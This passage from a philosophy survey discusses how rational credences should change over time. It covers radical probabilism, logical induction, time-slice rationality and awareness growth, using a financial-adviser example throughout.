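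Rigidity is not enough for coherence either. Suppose the adviser's credence in a complaint is 0.4 today, but she is sure that the voicemail will raise it to 0.7. A bookie can buy from her, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a complaint, then sell it back to her for $70 after the voicemail. She loses $30 even if she calculates her new credence in V as Jeffrey's formula requires.

### Learning from a black box

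Jeffrey wrote that radical probabilism doesn't require probabilities to rest on certainties, and that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots." He was opposing the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who held that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. On Jeffrey's view, an agent need not begin from an ideal, unbiased prior and may learn in ways it can't describe in advance.

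In the most general case, which philosophers call black-box learning, the agent has credences about what it might think after some experience but no account of how the experience will produce those opinions. The adviser's weekend with her predecessor, described in the previous section, is an example.

Skyrms applies his requirement to a black box by introducing bets on what the agent's credences will be tomorrow. The agent must satisfy Reflection, and therefore the martingale property, to avoid a sure loss on these bets.

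As before, an observer could describe such a learner as conditionalizing on its own later credences. Skyrms accepts that coherence requires conditioning of this kind, but points out that a proposition about one's own later credences is quite different from the reports of sense experience that C. I. Lewis had in mind. The agent can't use that proposition to work out what to believe, because it has access to the proposition only once it has reached its new opinion.

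In *Radical Probabilism*, Huttegger (2017) uses Reflection and the martingale property to decide when such a learner is dynamically consistent, meaning that its credences before and after learning fit together as its best estimates at each time. He holds that conditioning is the only consistent rule when an agent learns the truth of a factual proposition. The two principles extend the test to cases where no observational proposition can express what the agent has learned. Michael Goldstein, quoted in *Reflection* (Huttegger 2017), says that coherence guides how people express their beliefs at a single time, even though they may be unable to say precisely why they hold them. He thinks it can also guide their beliefs about how their opinions will change, even if they can't say why those changes will occur.

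The disputes about Reflection also apply to the test. Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* proposes two justifications, one of which is an undogmatic reading of the Dutch books for changes over time. Rescorla objected that those Dutch books assume people know their own credences. Zollman and Dorst's *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (2024) argues that the disagreement depends on whether agents who lack this knowledge can still be known to act reliably on their credences. Skyrms also assumes that the truth about everything eventually comes out and all bets are settled. Without that assumption, coherent credences may not obey the usual probability axioms. This matters for the adviser if nobody will ever establish what her client really prefers.

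When the assumption holds, the martingale property also implies that, under standard mathematical conditions, a coherent agent must expect its credence in any given proposition to converge eventually. The adviser may be unable to foresee any of the changes in her credence about a client, but she can't coherently expect it to swing between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

### Updating by thinking longer

An agent can also change its mind by thinking, without observing anything new. Suppose you want to know whether 1,000,003 is prime. About one number in fourteen of that size is prime, so you might start with a credence of 0.07. You then find that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, which raises a reasonable estimate to about 0.32. The usual Bayesian theory doesn't allow this change, because on a strict reading of its axioms, a coherent agent gives every mathematical truth a credence of 1 from the start.

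This problem, which researchers call logical uncertainty, gives radical probabilism a motive that Jeffrey doesn't seem to have had. An agent with limited computing power can't foresee all its later credences, even if it follows a definite procedure, because it hasn't yet run the calculations. As in Jeffrey's view, it can still trust the results of its further thinking before it knows them. But it need not trust all its later opinions, such as one produced by a drug.

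Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, turns this idea into an algorithm. It treats credences as prices in a market for tickets on mathematical and other claims. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on past prices, and they must be efficient, meaning that their running time doesn't grow too fast. The credences meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. To meet it, the algorithm simulates more and more traders and sets each day's prices so that their demands balance.

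This test is broader than the Dutch books above because a trader need not guarantee a profit in advance. Suppose the price of a ticket keeps falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60. A trader can buy each time it is low and sell each time it is high, making at least $0.20 per cycle. The trader may be left with a worthless ticket if the swings stop, but its winnings have no limit if they never do. Credences that meet the criterion must therefore converge. They must also become calibrated, at least where feedback is good. If claims priced at $0.80 kept coming true nine times in ten, a trader could keep profiting by buying them.

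Conditionalization doesn't guarantee this kind of convergence. Suppose the adviser thinks the client complains about either one report in three or two in three, with credence 0.5 in each, and treats the reports as independent. In fact, complaints come at random half the time. Whenever the numbers of complaints and non-complaints are equal, her credence in the higher rate returns to 0.5, and the next report moves it to 2/3 or 1/3. With probability 1, this happens infinitely often. Her credence has the martingale property throughout, and she is certain that it will settle down because she gives no credence to the true rate. A defender of conditionalization can fairly reply that she needed a better prior, but the rule includes no method for finding one.

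### Whether too little is left

Critics of this revival of radical probabilism object that it has very little content without what logical induction adds. A Dutch book is a fair test only if the bookie has no unfair advantage, which depends on what the agent could have known. Deciding what the agent could have known seems as hard as the original problem of how to form beliefs. Saying that an agent should trust a sound process of thought also doesn't settle which processes are sound. And if radical probabilism is a more permissive version of Bayesianism, it can't guarantee convergence or calibration, because it permits conditionalizers who lack both.

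The last point is correct. Calibration and convergence in the actual world come from extra conditions, such as the one about efficient traders, not from dropping the requirement to conditionalize. A radical probabilist therefore can't claim these guarantees while keeping the full freedom of the permissive view.

The best answer to the rest of the objection is that coherence is meant to constrain an agent's credences and plans without fully determining them. The probability axioms don't determine what credence to have in rain, but they exclude many combinations of credences. The martingale property likewise excludes any plan under which the agent can foresee the average direction of its own change. If the adviser is certain to learn whether the client complained, her expected later credence in V, given a complaint, must still be 0.25. She may end above or below 0.25 for reasons she can't now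 describe, but she can't plan to end at 0.4 whenever the client complains.

"Logical Induction" adds a constructive answer by stating a criterion that specifies which traders count and giving an algorithm that satisfies it. This one criterion explains why the reasoner's credences converge, become calibrated and come to support a slightly weakened form of Reflection, properties that would otherwise have no evident connection.

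The algorithm is itself a fixed rule for producing credences, so this answer won't satisfy anyone who hoped to do without rules. It allows credences to change in ways that the agent can't foresee and that no observation explains, but the procedure that produces them stays the same. An agent also has no reason to switch to another procedure just because that one meets the criterion too. Two agents whose procedures both meet it may disagree indefinitely about a mathematical claim that no proof will ever settle, and neither has to regard the other as the better judge, even if the other has been thinking for much longer.

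## The view that no rational norm binds an agent across time

Advocates of time-slice rationality hold that what an agent should believe at a given moment depends only on its mental state at that moment. A time slice is an agent as it is at a single moment. These advocates deny that an agent's credences at one time should fit in some way with its credences at another, a claim that defenders of conditionalization and radical probabilists both accept. Sarah Moss even reads conditionalization as a rule about a single time. Carr, in *Don't Stop Believing* (2015), quotes her as calling it naive to think that the rule literally says what credences to have later, given one's earlier credences.

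In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden (2015) compares a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in a day, without new evidence, with a conference of physicists who defend different interpretations. Only the first case seems irrational. Hedden thinks the physicists at the conference may disagree only because they have different evidence, and that they would have to agree if their evidence were exactly the same. On his view, the comparison does not show that people must agree with their past selves but not with each other.

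Hedden holds two theses. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not directly depend on your attitudes at other times. The past can still matter indirectly, because a memory of a complaint is part of the adviser's present state of mind. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should affect your opinions in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden therefore replaces Reflection with deference to experts, where an expert is anyone you believe has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. Your later self often qualifies, but so might a weather forecaster, or your past self if you have since forgotten something.

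### Identity, access and the bookie

One argument for these theses comes from puzzles about personal identity. A teletransporter destroys a traveller's body in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. If the Los Angeles duplicate then learns something, Hedden thinks the duplicate's present evidence determines what she should believe. Conditionalization requires the duplicate to base her credences on the traveller's only if they are the same person, so we would have to decide whether they are before we could apply it.

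A defender of conditionalization could replace identity with psychological continuity. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how a formula could make someone's earlier credences constrain her current ones to a matching degree. He also asks why continuity should matter at all, since it is not usually evidence about the question at hand.

His other argument appeals to internalism, the view that what one should rationally believe depends on one's perspective on the world. Hedden takes this perspective to consist of one's present mental state. On this view, the traveller to Shangri-La should lower her credence that she came by the mountains to 1/2, whereas conditionalization would leave her certain of it.

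Hedden answers the betting argument by comparing its victim to two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The second adviser likewise prefers to accept today's deals whatever he does later, and after a complaint he will prefer to buy the plain bet whatever he did earlier. Two prisoners who defect need not be irrational, and Hedden says the same of two time slices of one person. This is a good defence of someone who happens to change his mind, but Skyrms's reply to Christensen still applies to the second adviser, who holds both conflicting attitudes today.

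### A standard applied to present evidence

Hedden replaces conditionalization with a version of the ur-prior rule that corrected the first adviser's mistake. His ur-prior is a fixed measure of how strongly any body of evidence supports any claim. If P is the ur-prior and E is the agent's total current evidence, the agent's credence in H should be P(H given E).

As long as the agent loses no evidence, its credences change just as conditionalization requires. But suppose the first adviser has lowered her credence to 0.1 after two complaints, then forgets one of them and has no sign of having forgotten it. Her total evidence now contains only one complaint, so if the ur-prior agrees with her table, her credence should return to 0.25.

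The rule also handles a problem that Jonathan Weisberg raised for conditionalization. You see a jellybean, become certain that it is red, and then learn that you may be colour-blind. Before you looked, you thought colour-blindness had no bearing on the jellybean's colour, and conditionalizing on "it is red" cannot change that. Conditionalization therefore leaves you certain. Hedden says that "it is red" drops out of your evidence when you hear about your eyesight, so your credence that the jellybean is red falls.

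Cassell, in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, argues that the rule fails when memory and present experience conflict. On Monday it seems to the adviser that the client complained, and on Tuesday it seems to her that the client did not. If she remembers Monday's evidence, her total evidence on Tuesday is contradictory, so she cannot update on it. She could ignore her memory whenever it causes a conflict, but Cassell calls this arbitrary, since the new impression may be the mistaken one. She could also treat only how things seemed on each day as evidence, which removes the contradiction. Cassell objects that the rule would then depend on a particular theory of evidence, whereas Hedden presents it as compatible with almost any. That seems a minor drawback, because the rule itself can be kept.

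Meacham proposed a different replacement in 2010, which does not need a uniquely correct ur-prior. The agent averages the recommendations of the credence functions it may previously have had, weighted by how confident it now is that it had each one. Suppose an adviser hears a complaint and is 80 percent confident that her earlier credence in V given a complaint was 0.25, and 20 percent confident that it was 0.4. Her new credence in V should then be 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28. Cassell points out that the rule gives no answer if she has no opinion about her earlier credences. If she is wrongly certain that the figure was 0.4, she must adopt 0.4, which is not what conditionalization requires. Cassell proposes instead that the agent use its beliefs about reliability to weigh remembered evidence against new evidence.

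### Coming to weigh simplicity differently

Suppose two theories of why clients complain fit everything the adviser has seen. One is simpler, and the other is more unified, meaning it explains more kinds of behaviour in the same way. The adviser cares most about simplicity and has credence 0.6 in the simpler theory. Later she comes to think that unification matters more, and her credence in the simpler theory drops to 0.4. Conditionalization forbids this change because she has no new evidence, but Meacham suggests that such a change need not be irrational if reasonable people can disagree about how much simplicity and unification matter.

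Whether a rule based on ur-priors allows the change depends on what an ur-prior is. If it is the agent's initial credence function, the change is still irrational, because nothing she comes to value later can alter her initial credences. The change is also irrational if the rule requires a single function to fit her credences and evidence throughout her life, since no function gives both 0.6 and 0.4 on the same evidence. Meacham prefers to identify the ur-prior with the agent's evidential standards, which are part of her present state of mind. These might be what she finds plausible apart from any evidence, or her beliefs about what one should believe. On this view, if the adviser's standards change, her credences should change with them.

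If an agent's standards were just its dispositions to form beliefs, the rule would be empty, because it would require the agent to believe whatever it was disposed to believe. Meacham therefore considers requiring the agent to use the rational standards closest to its own. But two such sets might be equally close, and a simple version of the requirement would let the agent switch between them every day. A stricter version would make the agent use the same set at all times, but after a single slip it could never comply again, so the requirement would give it no guidance on correcting the slip. Meacham could avoid both problems by giving one of the tied sets priority, but he finds it hard to see what would break the tie.

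### One acceptable standard or several

No such ties arise for Hedden, because he accepts Uniqueness, the thesis that for any body of evidence there is exactly one rational state of belief. If this is right, an agent should always use the one correct standard, and an agent with the wrong standard must change it at once, however long it has used it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.25 after a complaint. The second adviser is then wrong to move to 0.4 because the evidence does not support it. His earlier conditional credence of 0.25 is irrelevant, since he would be just as wrong if it had always been 0.4.

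Hedden argues that anyone who thinks several standards are acceptable must regard their own as a historical accident. He also thinks that evidence cannot support a claim to two different degrees. Jurors who hear the same trial may seem to disagree reasonably, but their memories and background knowledge differ, so their total evidence does too. Critics do not see what could make one ur-prior correct, and attempts to derive it from a few formal principles have failed. Hedden replies that less formal considerations, such as simplicity and explanatory power, may determine it. Where these conflict and there is no best way to weigh them, he recommends an imprecise opinion covering all the reasonable weightings. An adviser who could defend either 0.25 or 0.4 would not choose between them, so she would have no reason to switch from one to the other.

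If several precise standards are acceptable, the time-slice view permits far more. The adviser can use one today and another tomorrow, because each is acceptable when she uses it and she is not bound by yesterday's opinion. For people who accept this but want to rule out constant switching, Hedden suggests a norm against being disposed, at any moment, to abandon one's present credences for others. The second adviser violates this norm today, because he plans to depart from his own conditional credence. The norm does not rule out an unplanned change of heart by the first adviser on Monday, and the betting argument has nearly the same limit.

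### Discarded evidence and random change

Carr argues that without norms across time, too much counts as rational. A man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them. He involuntarily discards the evidence, so that he no longer has any beliefs about the study, and remains as confident as before. Carr regards this as a standard example of irrationality, yet his opinion now fits the evidence he has left.

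Carr also imagines someone whose beliefs change at random every minute. If you ask where she is from, she says Orlando, a minute later Paris, and a minute after that Guelph. Her credences are coherent at every moment and fit her current experiences. A time-slice theorist must call her ideally rational, although she is plainly doing worse than someone with stable beliefs.

Hedden distinguishes ignoring evidence from losing it. If the man still remembers the study but ignores it, it remains part of his total evidence and his confidence is irrational. If a bias has erased it, the remaining belief is rational, although he is irrational while he has the bias. Hedden compares this to a bias that keeps someone away from bookshops where he would have found the evidence. To address random change, he imagines a demon that keeps altering someone's experiences and erasing her memory of the alterations.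 Her beliefs should then change just as often, which he calls "bizarre and unfortunate" but not irrational.

Carr accepts that people often cannot help forgetting, but denies that this makes forgetting ideal. Someone who cannot stop believing contradictions may also be doing his best, but his beliefs are still not ideal. She compares rational norms to traffic laws, under which a driver who has broken the speed limit must still pay the fine. Likewise, an agent that cannot be coherent over time should still be coherent at each moment. Hedden agrees that selective forgetting leaves a person worse off epistemically, but he says the same of not being omniscient. So they agree that losing evidence is bad for an agent's beliefs, but disagree about whether it is a failure of rationality.

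Carr does not insist that the ideal is conditionalization. Christensen imagined a device that replaces your credences on a topic with those of someone better informed. In Carr's version, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. You learn that a toss landed heads, which raises your credence that the coin is biased to 0.6, and a colleague learns whether it is biased. Your expected squared error is 0 about the toss and 0.24 about the bias if you keep your credences, but 0.1375 about the toss and 0 about the bias if you swap them for your colleague's. The swap therefore lowers your total expected error, even though it violates conditionalization. This does not refute Greaves and Wallace's proof, because you do not know in advance which credences you will receive, so the swap is not one of the plans they compare. Carr leaves open whether to treat the swap as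 a practical choice, which norms of belief do not govern, or to adopt a looser norm that permits it.

### When the evidence gets worse

Schwarz argues that a rational agent must sometimes keep beliefs that its present evidence no longer supports. In his main example, you build a duplicate of your brain in a vat and activate it on Friday. The brain has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If these are your only evidence, and they favour neither possibility, your credence that you are the person and not the brain should be 1/2. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the person, because you were confident of this on Monday and may have learned nothing unexpected since then.

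He argues that following the evidence here would expose you to a familiar kind of sure loss. On Monday you would pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school, and on Saturday you would sell it back for $0.60. You could also manipulate your own opinions. If you had a lump in your neck that might be cancer, you could have someone make 100 copies of you, each with a harmless cyst. Your credence that your own lump is harmless should then be at least 100/101, although you have learned nothing about your health.

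One reply is that your evidence includes genuine memories, which the brain in the vat lacks. Schwarz answers with a case in which one of three chests contains a treasure. You look inside the red chest on Monday and the green chest on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, someone alters your mind that night so that you seem to remember an empty chest. If the treasure is in the blue chest, you have two genuine memories of empty chests and should be confident that it is there. If it is in the red or the green chest, you have only one genuine memory, which leaves two possibilities, so your credence in blue should be 1/2. Your credence in blue started at 1/3, so it is certain to rise.

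Hedden could say that you lose information in these cases, which is merely unfortunate. Schwarz has another case in which you lose none. You and your friend Pedro go to sleep, and someone tosses a coin with a 0.99 chance of heads. If it lands heads, you wake in one of 100 rooms and a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies, who wake in the others. If it lands tails, the machine splits you instead. You wake and notice that you are not Pedro. If you are equally likely to be any of the people in the rooms, the probability of not being a Pedro is 0.01 given heads and 0.99 given tails. Multiplying each by the chance of that outcome gives the same result, so your evidence now supports heads only to degree 1/2. Schwarz says you should remain 0.99 confident in heads, because you knew all along that you would have this experience.

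That last step assumes that your copies would count as you for the purpose of updating, even if you would not survive the split. A time-slice theorist could instead accept 1/2, or deny that you are equally likely to be anyone in the rooms. Schwarz sees no good motive for the denial, but admits he has little hope of persuading anyone committed to matching belief to evidence.

### Norms on how beliefs change

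The time-slice view is appealing if one imagines an agent asking what to believe now, since the agent's old credences may seem no more relevant than anyone else's. Schwarz thinks this misreads conditionalization, which governs how a state of belief should develop and does not require the agent to look up its earlier state. If you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and take one out, you should believe that one is left, because you should have retained the information about the two. He adds that if we joined one-second segments of many rational agents in random order, we would not recognise the result as an agent.

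Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that norms on change can exist even if Synchronicity is true. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because it does not move at any instant. What an agent should believe at each moment may depend only on its mental state then, but other norms may apply to what it does over an interval. For example, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at a single instant, but people can disobey it over an interval. Such norms are compatible with internalism, because the rationality of an hour's thinking would depend on the agent's mental life during that hour. Ulf Hlobil likewise argues that there are norms on changes of attitude because there are norms on reasoning.

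Podgorski applies these norms to processes, in which one mental state causes another, rather than to mere sequences of credences. A series of lightning strikes could rearrange someone's credences exactly as conditionalization requires, but she would not have reasoned well. His view also avoids the teletransporter puzzle. The traveller's mental states cause those of both duplicates, so the norms can apply whether or not she survives.

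A time-slice theorist could answer that reasoning is good whenever it produces a belief that the evidence supports, so a norm on the result is enough. But an agent responding to evidence starts forming a belief at one time and finishes at another, and Podgorski argues that no relation between beliefs and evidence at a single time can explain why the whole process is rational.

If he is right, it matters how an agent's standards changed. The adviser's change could be rational, even without new evidence, if she came to value unification over simplicity by thinking about which theories have succeeded. If a blow to the head caused the same change, she did not reason her way to it, even if her new standards are just as acceptable as her old ones.

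## When a possibility was missing: the case that change is required

Suppose it occurs to the first adviser that her client may want her to ask each time, rather than adopt either candour or comfort as a standing policy. Her table has no row for this possibility, and she can't add one by conditionalizing.

### Zero credence and no credence

Suppose she had considered this possibility (H) and given it a credence of 0. If P(H) is 0, then P(H and E) is also 0, because "H and E" can't be more probable than H. P(H given E) is therefore 0 for any evidence E with a positive credence. Even a letter from the client saying "ask me first" would leave her credence in H at 0, provided she had given some credence to receiving one. If her credence in receiving one had been 0, the formula would divide by zero and be undefined. Jeffrey conditioning can't raise her credence in H either, because it averages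 conditional credences that are all 0.

She had never thought about it, which is different from giving it a credence of 0. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event a credence of 0 is certain it won't happen and would bet everything she owns against it. Someone unaware of the event is also unaware of its negation, so she has no opinion to bet on.

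The standard Bayesian model leaves the adviser equally stuck in both states. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, describe a learner that starts with a fixed set of hypotheses. If one of them is true, the learner will converge on it with probability 1, at least when the set is countable. A hypothesis formulated later has credence 0 and keeps it, so a learner whose initial set omits the truth may remain wrong forever. They add that no learner can avoid this by including every possible truth at the start, in practice or in theory.

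Noticing the third possibility gives the adviser a reason to change her credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, gives a betting argument that he credits to Abner Shimony. At those credences she would pay $50 for a $100 ticket on candour and $50 for a $100 ticket on comfort. She used to be certain that the two tickets would return her $100. Now she sees that both will lose if the client wants her to ask, so she may lose $100 and can't gain anything. The loss is possible rather than guaranteed, and Pettigrew considers such arguments slightly less compelling than ordinary Dutch books. Still, she can avoid it only by lowering at least one of her old credences, although she has learned nothing about this client. The argument doesn't determine which one she should lower or by how much.

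### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. Richard Bradley defended a version of it in 2017. The rule is that awareness growth should leave the ratios between old credences unchanged. In the formulation of Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, if A and B are incompatible and both had positive credences, then

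P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P is the agent's credence function before the growth and P⁺ is the one after it. They apply the rule only to "basic" propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or".

When the adviser adds a row to her table, reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratios among her credences in the cells that were already there. This idea comes from conditionalization, which keeps the ratios among the remaining cells when she deletes a column. If, after adding the row, she learned that the client doesn't want her to ask, conditionalizing would return her to exactly her old credences.

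The rule doesn't determine how much credence a new possibility should get. If the agent gives it 0.2, her remaining credences depend on which ratio she keeps.

| Ratio kept | Candour | Comfort | Ask each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour to comfort | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Candour to not-candour | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Comfort to not-comfort | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

These ratios used to be the same, because "prefers comfort" and "doesn't prefer candour" described the same row, but the two phrases now describe different things. If she kept both of the first two ratios, the new possibility would get credence 0. So she must decide which of her old propositions survive, and in what form, before she can apply the rule. The restriction to basic propositions selects 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but only because she happens to think of comfort as basic and of not-candour as a negation. Steele and Stefánsson accept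 that the rule depends on the agent's language in this way and regard the dependence as a real feature of her awareness.

The choice also affects what she will learn later. Suppose a client who wants her to ask would complain about an unrequested frank report nine times in ten. If she starts from 0.4 for candour, 0.4 for comfort and 0.2 for asking, a complaint changes these to 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36. If she starts from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it changes them to about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39, so comfort only ties with asking.

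A discovery can also remove old possibilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) describe an injured athlete who is considering a painkiller. He is sure he will be out until next year without it, and thinks he has an even chance of competing next month with it. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. He now thinks that if he takes it, he will either return next year or never compete again. Karni and colleagues' rule keeps credence ratios only among the old possibilities that survive. Here only the return next year survives, so there is no ratio to keep, and the rule doesn't constrain how he divides his credence between returning then and never competing again.

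### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be relevant to the comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests they may be planning your surprise party, a possibility you had not considered.

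Suppose your credence was 0.8 that they were having an affair and 0.2 that they were only friends. You now give 0.5 to the party, which would mean that they are only friends, and divide the remaining 0.5 in the same ratio as before. Your credence in an affair drops to 0.4 and your credence that they are only friends rises to 0.6, so the ratio changes from 4:1 to 2:3. This seems reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson think something similar happened when Einstein introduced special relativity. Physicists had never entertained the theory, and it changed their relative confidence in old claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

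Both examples are expansions, which add a possibility outside those the agent had considered. A refinement, which splits old possibilities into finer ones, can cause the same problem. For example, you have a credence of 0.5 that the cinema will show a thriller tonight and 0.5 that it will show a comedy. You then realise that the film, which will be in French or German, may use easy or difficult language. You think easy language is more likely because the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. If your credence in easy language is 0.8, and your credence in a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, your credence in a thriller rises to 0.62.

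Defenders of the rule could reply that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no old ratio has changed. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this would save the rule but take away most of its interest. A defender might also say that in the cinema case you were only correcting sloppy reasoning, since you already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson grant that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but they say the distinction between easy and difficult language supplied a step you were missing.

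Another reply divides the change into two steps. You first add the new possibility and keep the old ratios, then separately learn something that revises those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the second step for you to learn from. Their objection is convincing for the cinema but less clearly so for the party, because your friend's suggestion may itself be evidence, especially if she would know about a party, though the same thought could have come to you unprompted.

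A more modest rule would keep the old credences fixed only on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. Steele and Stefánsson call this Awareness Rigidity. Your response to the party satisfies it, since your credence in an affair is still 0.8 on the supposition that there is no party. The adviser's 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 satisfy it too. But in a refinement, one of the old possibilities is certain to be true, so the rule requires every old credence to stay the same, and the cinema example counts against that. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational agent could violate the rule in an expansion. On their diagnosis, awareness growth changes how an agent understands all its old propositions, so no clear line separates the credences it affects from those it doesn't.

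### The other tenant and the other tails

Two examples in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) match the first two rows of the adviser's table of ratios. In one, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then you realize there might be another tenant. Intuitively, the landlord and Bob should remain equally probable. If you give the other tenant 0.2, the landlord and Bob each get 0.4, and your credence that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6.

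In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you have a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in the lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Your credence in heads should stay at 0.5, so if you give Stonehenge 0.2, your credence in the lion falls to 0.3.

The two cases have the same formal structure, so no purely formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism can give the right answer in both. Mahtani shows that a restriction from an earlier manuscript by Steele and Stefánsson gives a sensible answer about the tenant but allows your credence in tails to rise above your credence in heads. In the adviser's case, the right answer depends on the basis for her credences. If she had simply divided her credence between the kinds of client she could think of, she should lower both credences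 to make room for a third kind. If she had good records showing that half of all clients prefer candour, she should keep her credence of 0.5, just as you should keep your credence in heads.

Mahtani thinks the cases differ because agents have attitudes to possibilities that they have never consciously considered. Suppose you learn that Bob has a fellow tenant. You will be mildly interested if this is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, but astonished if you have stayed in this small flat many times and the others tell you all their news. You had not thought of another tenant in either version, so something else must explain the difference. She suggests that you may have had a credence in the other tenant all along, in the sense that you were disposed to bet or react in certain ways. If evidence such as an unfamiliar voice in the shower then brings the possibility to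 mind, ordinary conditionalization can determine your new credences.

She offers this only as a sketch and doesn't apply it to radically new concepts. It also gives no rule for a possibility that simply occurs to you, although she notes that Bayesians have the same difficulty whenever people change their minds by thinking. An agent that can't consult its hidden attitudes also can't use them to work out what to believe, much as Jeffrey's listener couldn't use a description of Gielgud's voice.

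Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from the same cases. He separates awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its awareness, which includes deciding which propositions in its new state are the same as those in its old one, and then extends its beliefs to the new propositions. He argues that reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and can handle Mahtani's cases once the first stage has settled which propositions are the same. The adviser would first decide whether her old row for comfort now stands for comfort alone or for everything other than candour, and only then keep a ratio. His formal model leaves that decision to the agent. He proposes that agents make it conservatively, by preserving any earlier reasoning about the structure of their possibilities that the discovery has not disturbed. He spells out this proposal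 only for a special case.

### A row for everything else

A Bayesian could reply that the adviser should have had a third row from the start. Shimony introduced the catch-all hypothesis, which is true if none of the hypotheses under serious consideration is. Suppose the adviser had begun with 0.4 for candour, 0.4 for comfort and 0.2 for something else. When she thought of the client who wants her to ask, she could split the 0.2, giving 0.15 to that client and 0.05 to whatever else remains, without changing her credences in candour and comfort. An agent with such a row recognises that there may be possibilities it hasn't thought of.

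Many philosophers distrust catch-alls. Wesley Salmon thought their probability was intractable, because nobody can work out how well an unspecified hypothesis fits the evidence. When the adviser hears a complaint, she needs to know how probable that complaint would be if the client wanted "something else", which depends on what the something else is. Steele and Stefánsson add that an agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those it can't articulate, to fully understand "none of the above".

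De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and the orthodox Bayesianism that uses them. She argues that people can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to specify it. Suppose someone gives you a wrapped book, and the only genres you can think of are novels and poems. If the giver loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think the book is something else. A physicist who knows how many once-successful theories have failed likewise has reason to expect that nobody has formulated the true theory yet. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A layperson who hears that the candidates are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than "some other theory".

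De Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesians need catch-alls whether or not awareness ever grows. They apply the probability axioms to a set of propositions that contains the negation of each of its members. They also count a proposition as trivially true only if it is necessary, and it isn't necessary that a book is a novel or a collection of poems. So anyone who entertains "novel or poems" must also entertain its negation, which is the catch-all. On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, in which you become able to draw a distinction you couldn't draw before. When you come to think of short stories, for example, you split "something else" into short stories and the rest.

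This is a neat account of what awareness growth is, but de Canson distinguishes that question from which norms govern it. Refinement alone doesn't determine that the adviser should divide 0.2 into 0.15 and 0.05. The catch-all helps only an agent that gave it some credence, and the adviser's initial credences of 0.5 and 0.5 left none for it. By orthodox standards, she was therefore certain, without good grounds, that the client wanted one thing or the other. Conditionalization can't remove that certainty, so she must depart from the rule to correct it.

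### What the arguments for conditionalization support here

One might hope that the arguments for conditionalization would also settle how credences should respond to awareness growth. Pettigrew extends six of them and finds that they no longer agree. (The question doesn't arise for Hedden and others who accept Uniqueness.)

Two of the arguments, one by Brown and one by Greaves and Wallace, compare the expected values of plans. To compare them, the adviser needs a credence in each situation that would trigger a different part of the plan. She has credences about complaints, but she can't have had one in "I will think of a client who wants me to ask", because forming it would have meant thinking of that client. Without that credence she can't compare the plans, so the arguments don't rule out any response. For the same reason, she can't consciously plan for a specific possibility she hasn't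 considered, though she may still be disposed to respond in a particular way. An artificial agent that settles its whole policy in advance can't consciously plan for such a possibility either.

According to two other arguments, one from betting losses and one from inaccuracy, an agent's present credences must be an average of the credences it might later have. This condition does apply to awareness growth, but it rules out very little. In Pettigrew's example, you have a credence of 0.5 that Jan is on the political left and 0.5 that she is on the right. If you come to distinguish socialists from communists, you will lower your credence that she is on the left to 5/12. If you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives, you will raise it to 7/12. Neither response makes much sense, but the condition allows both because they average to 0.5. An observer who sees only one odd response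 can always suppose that another possible response would have balanced it.

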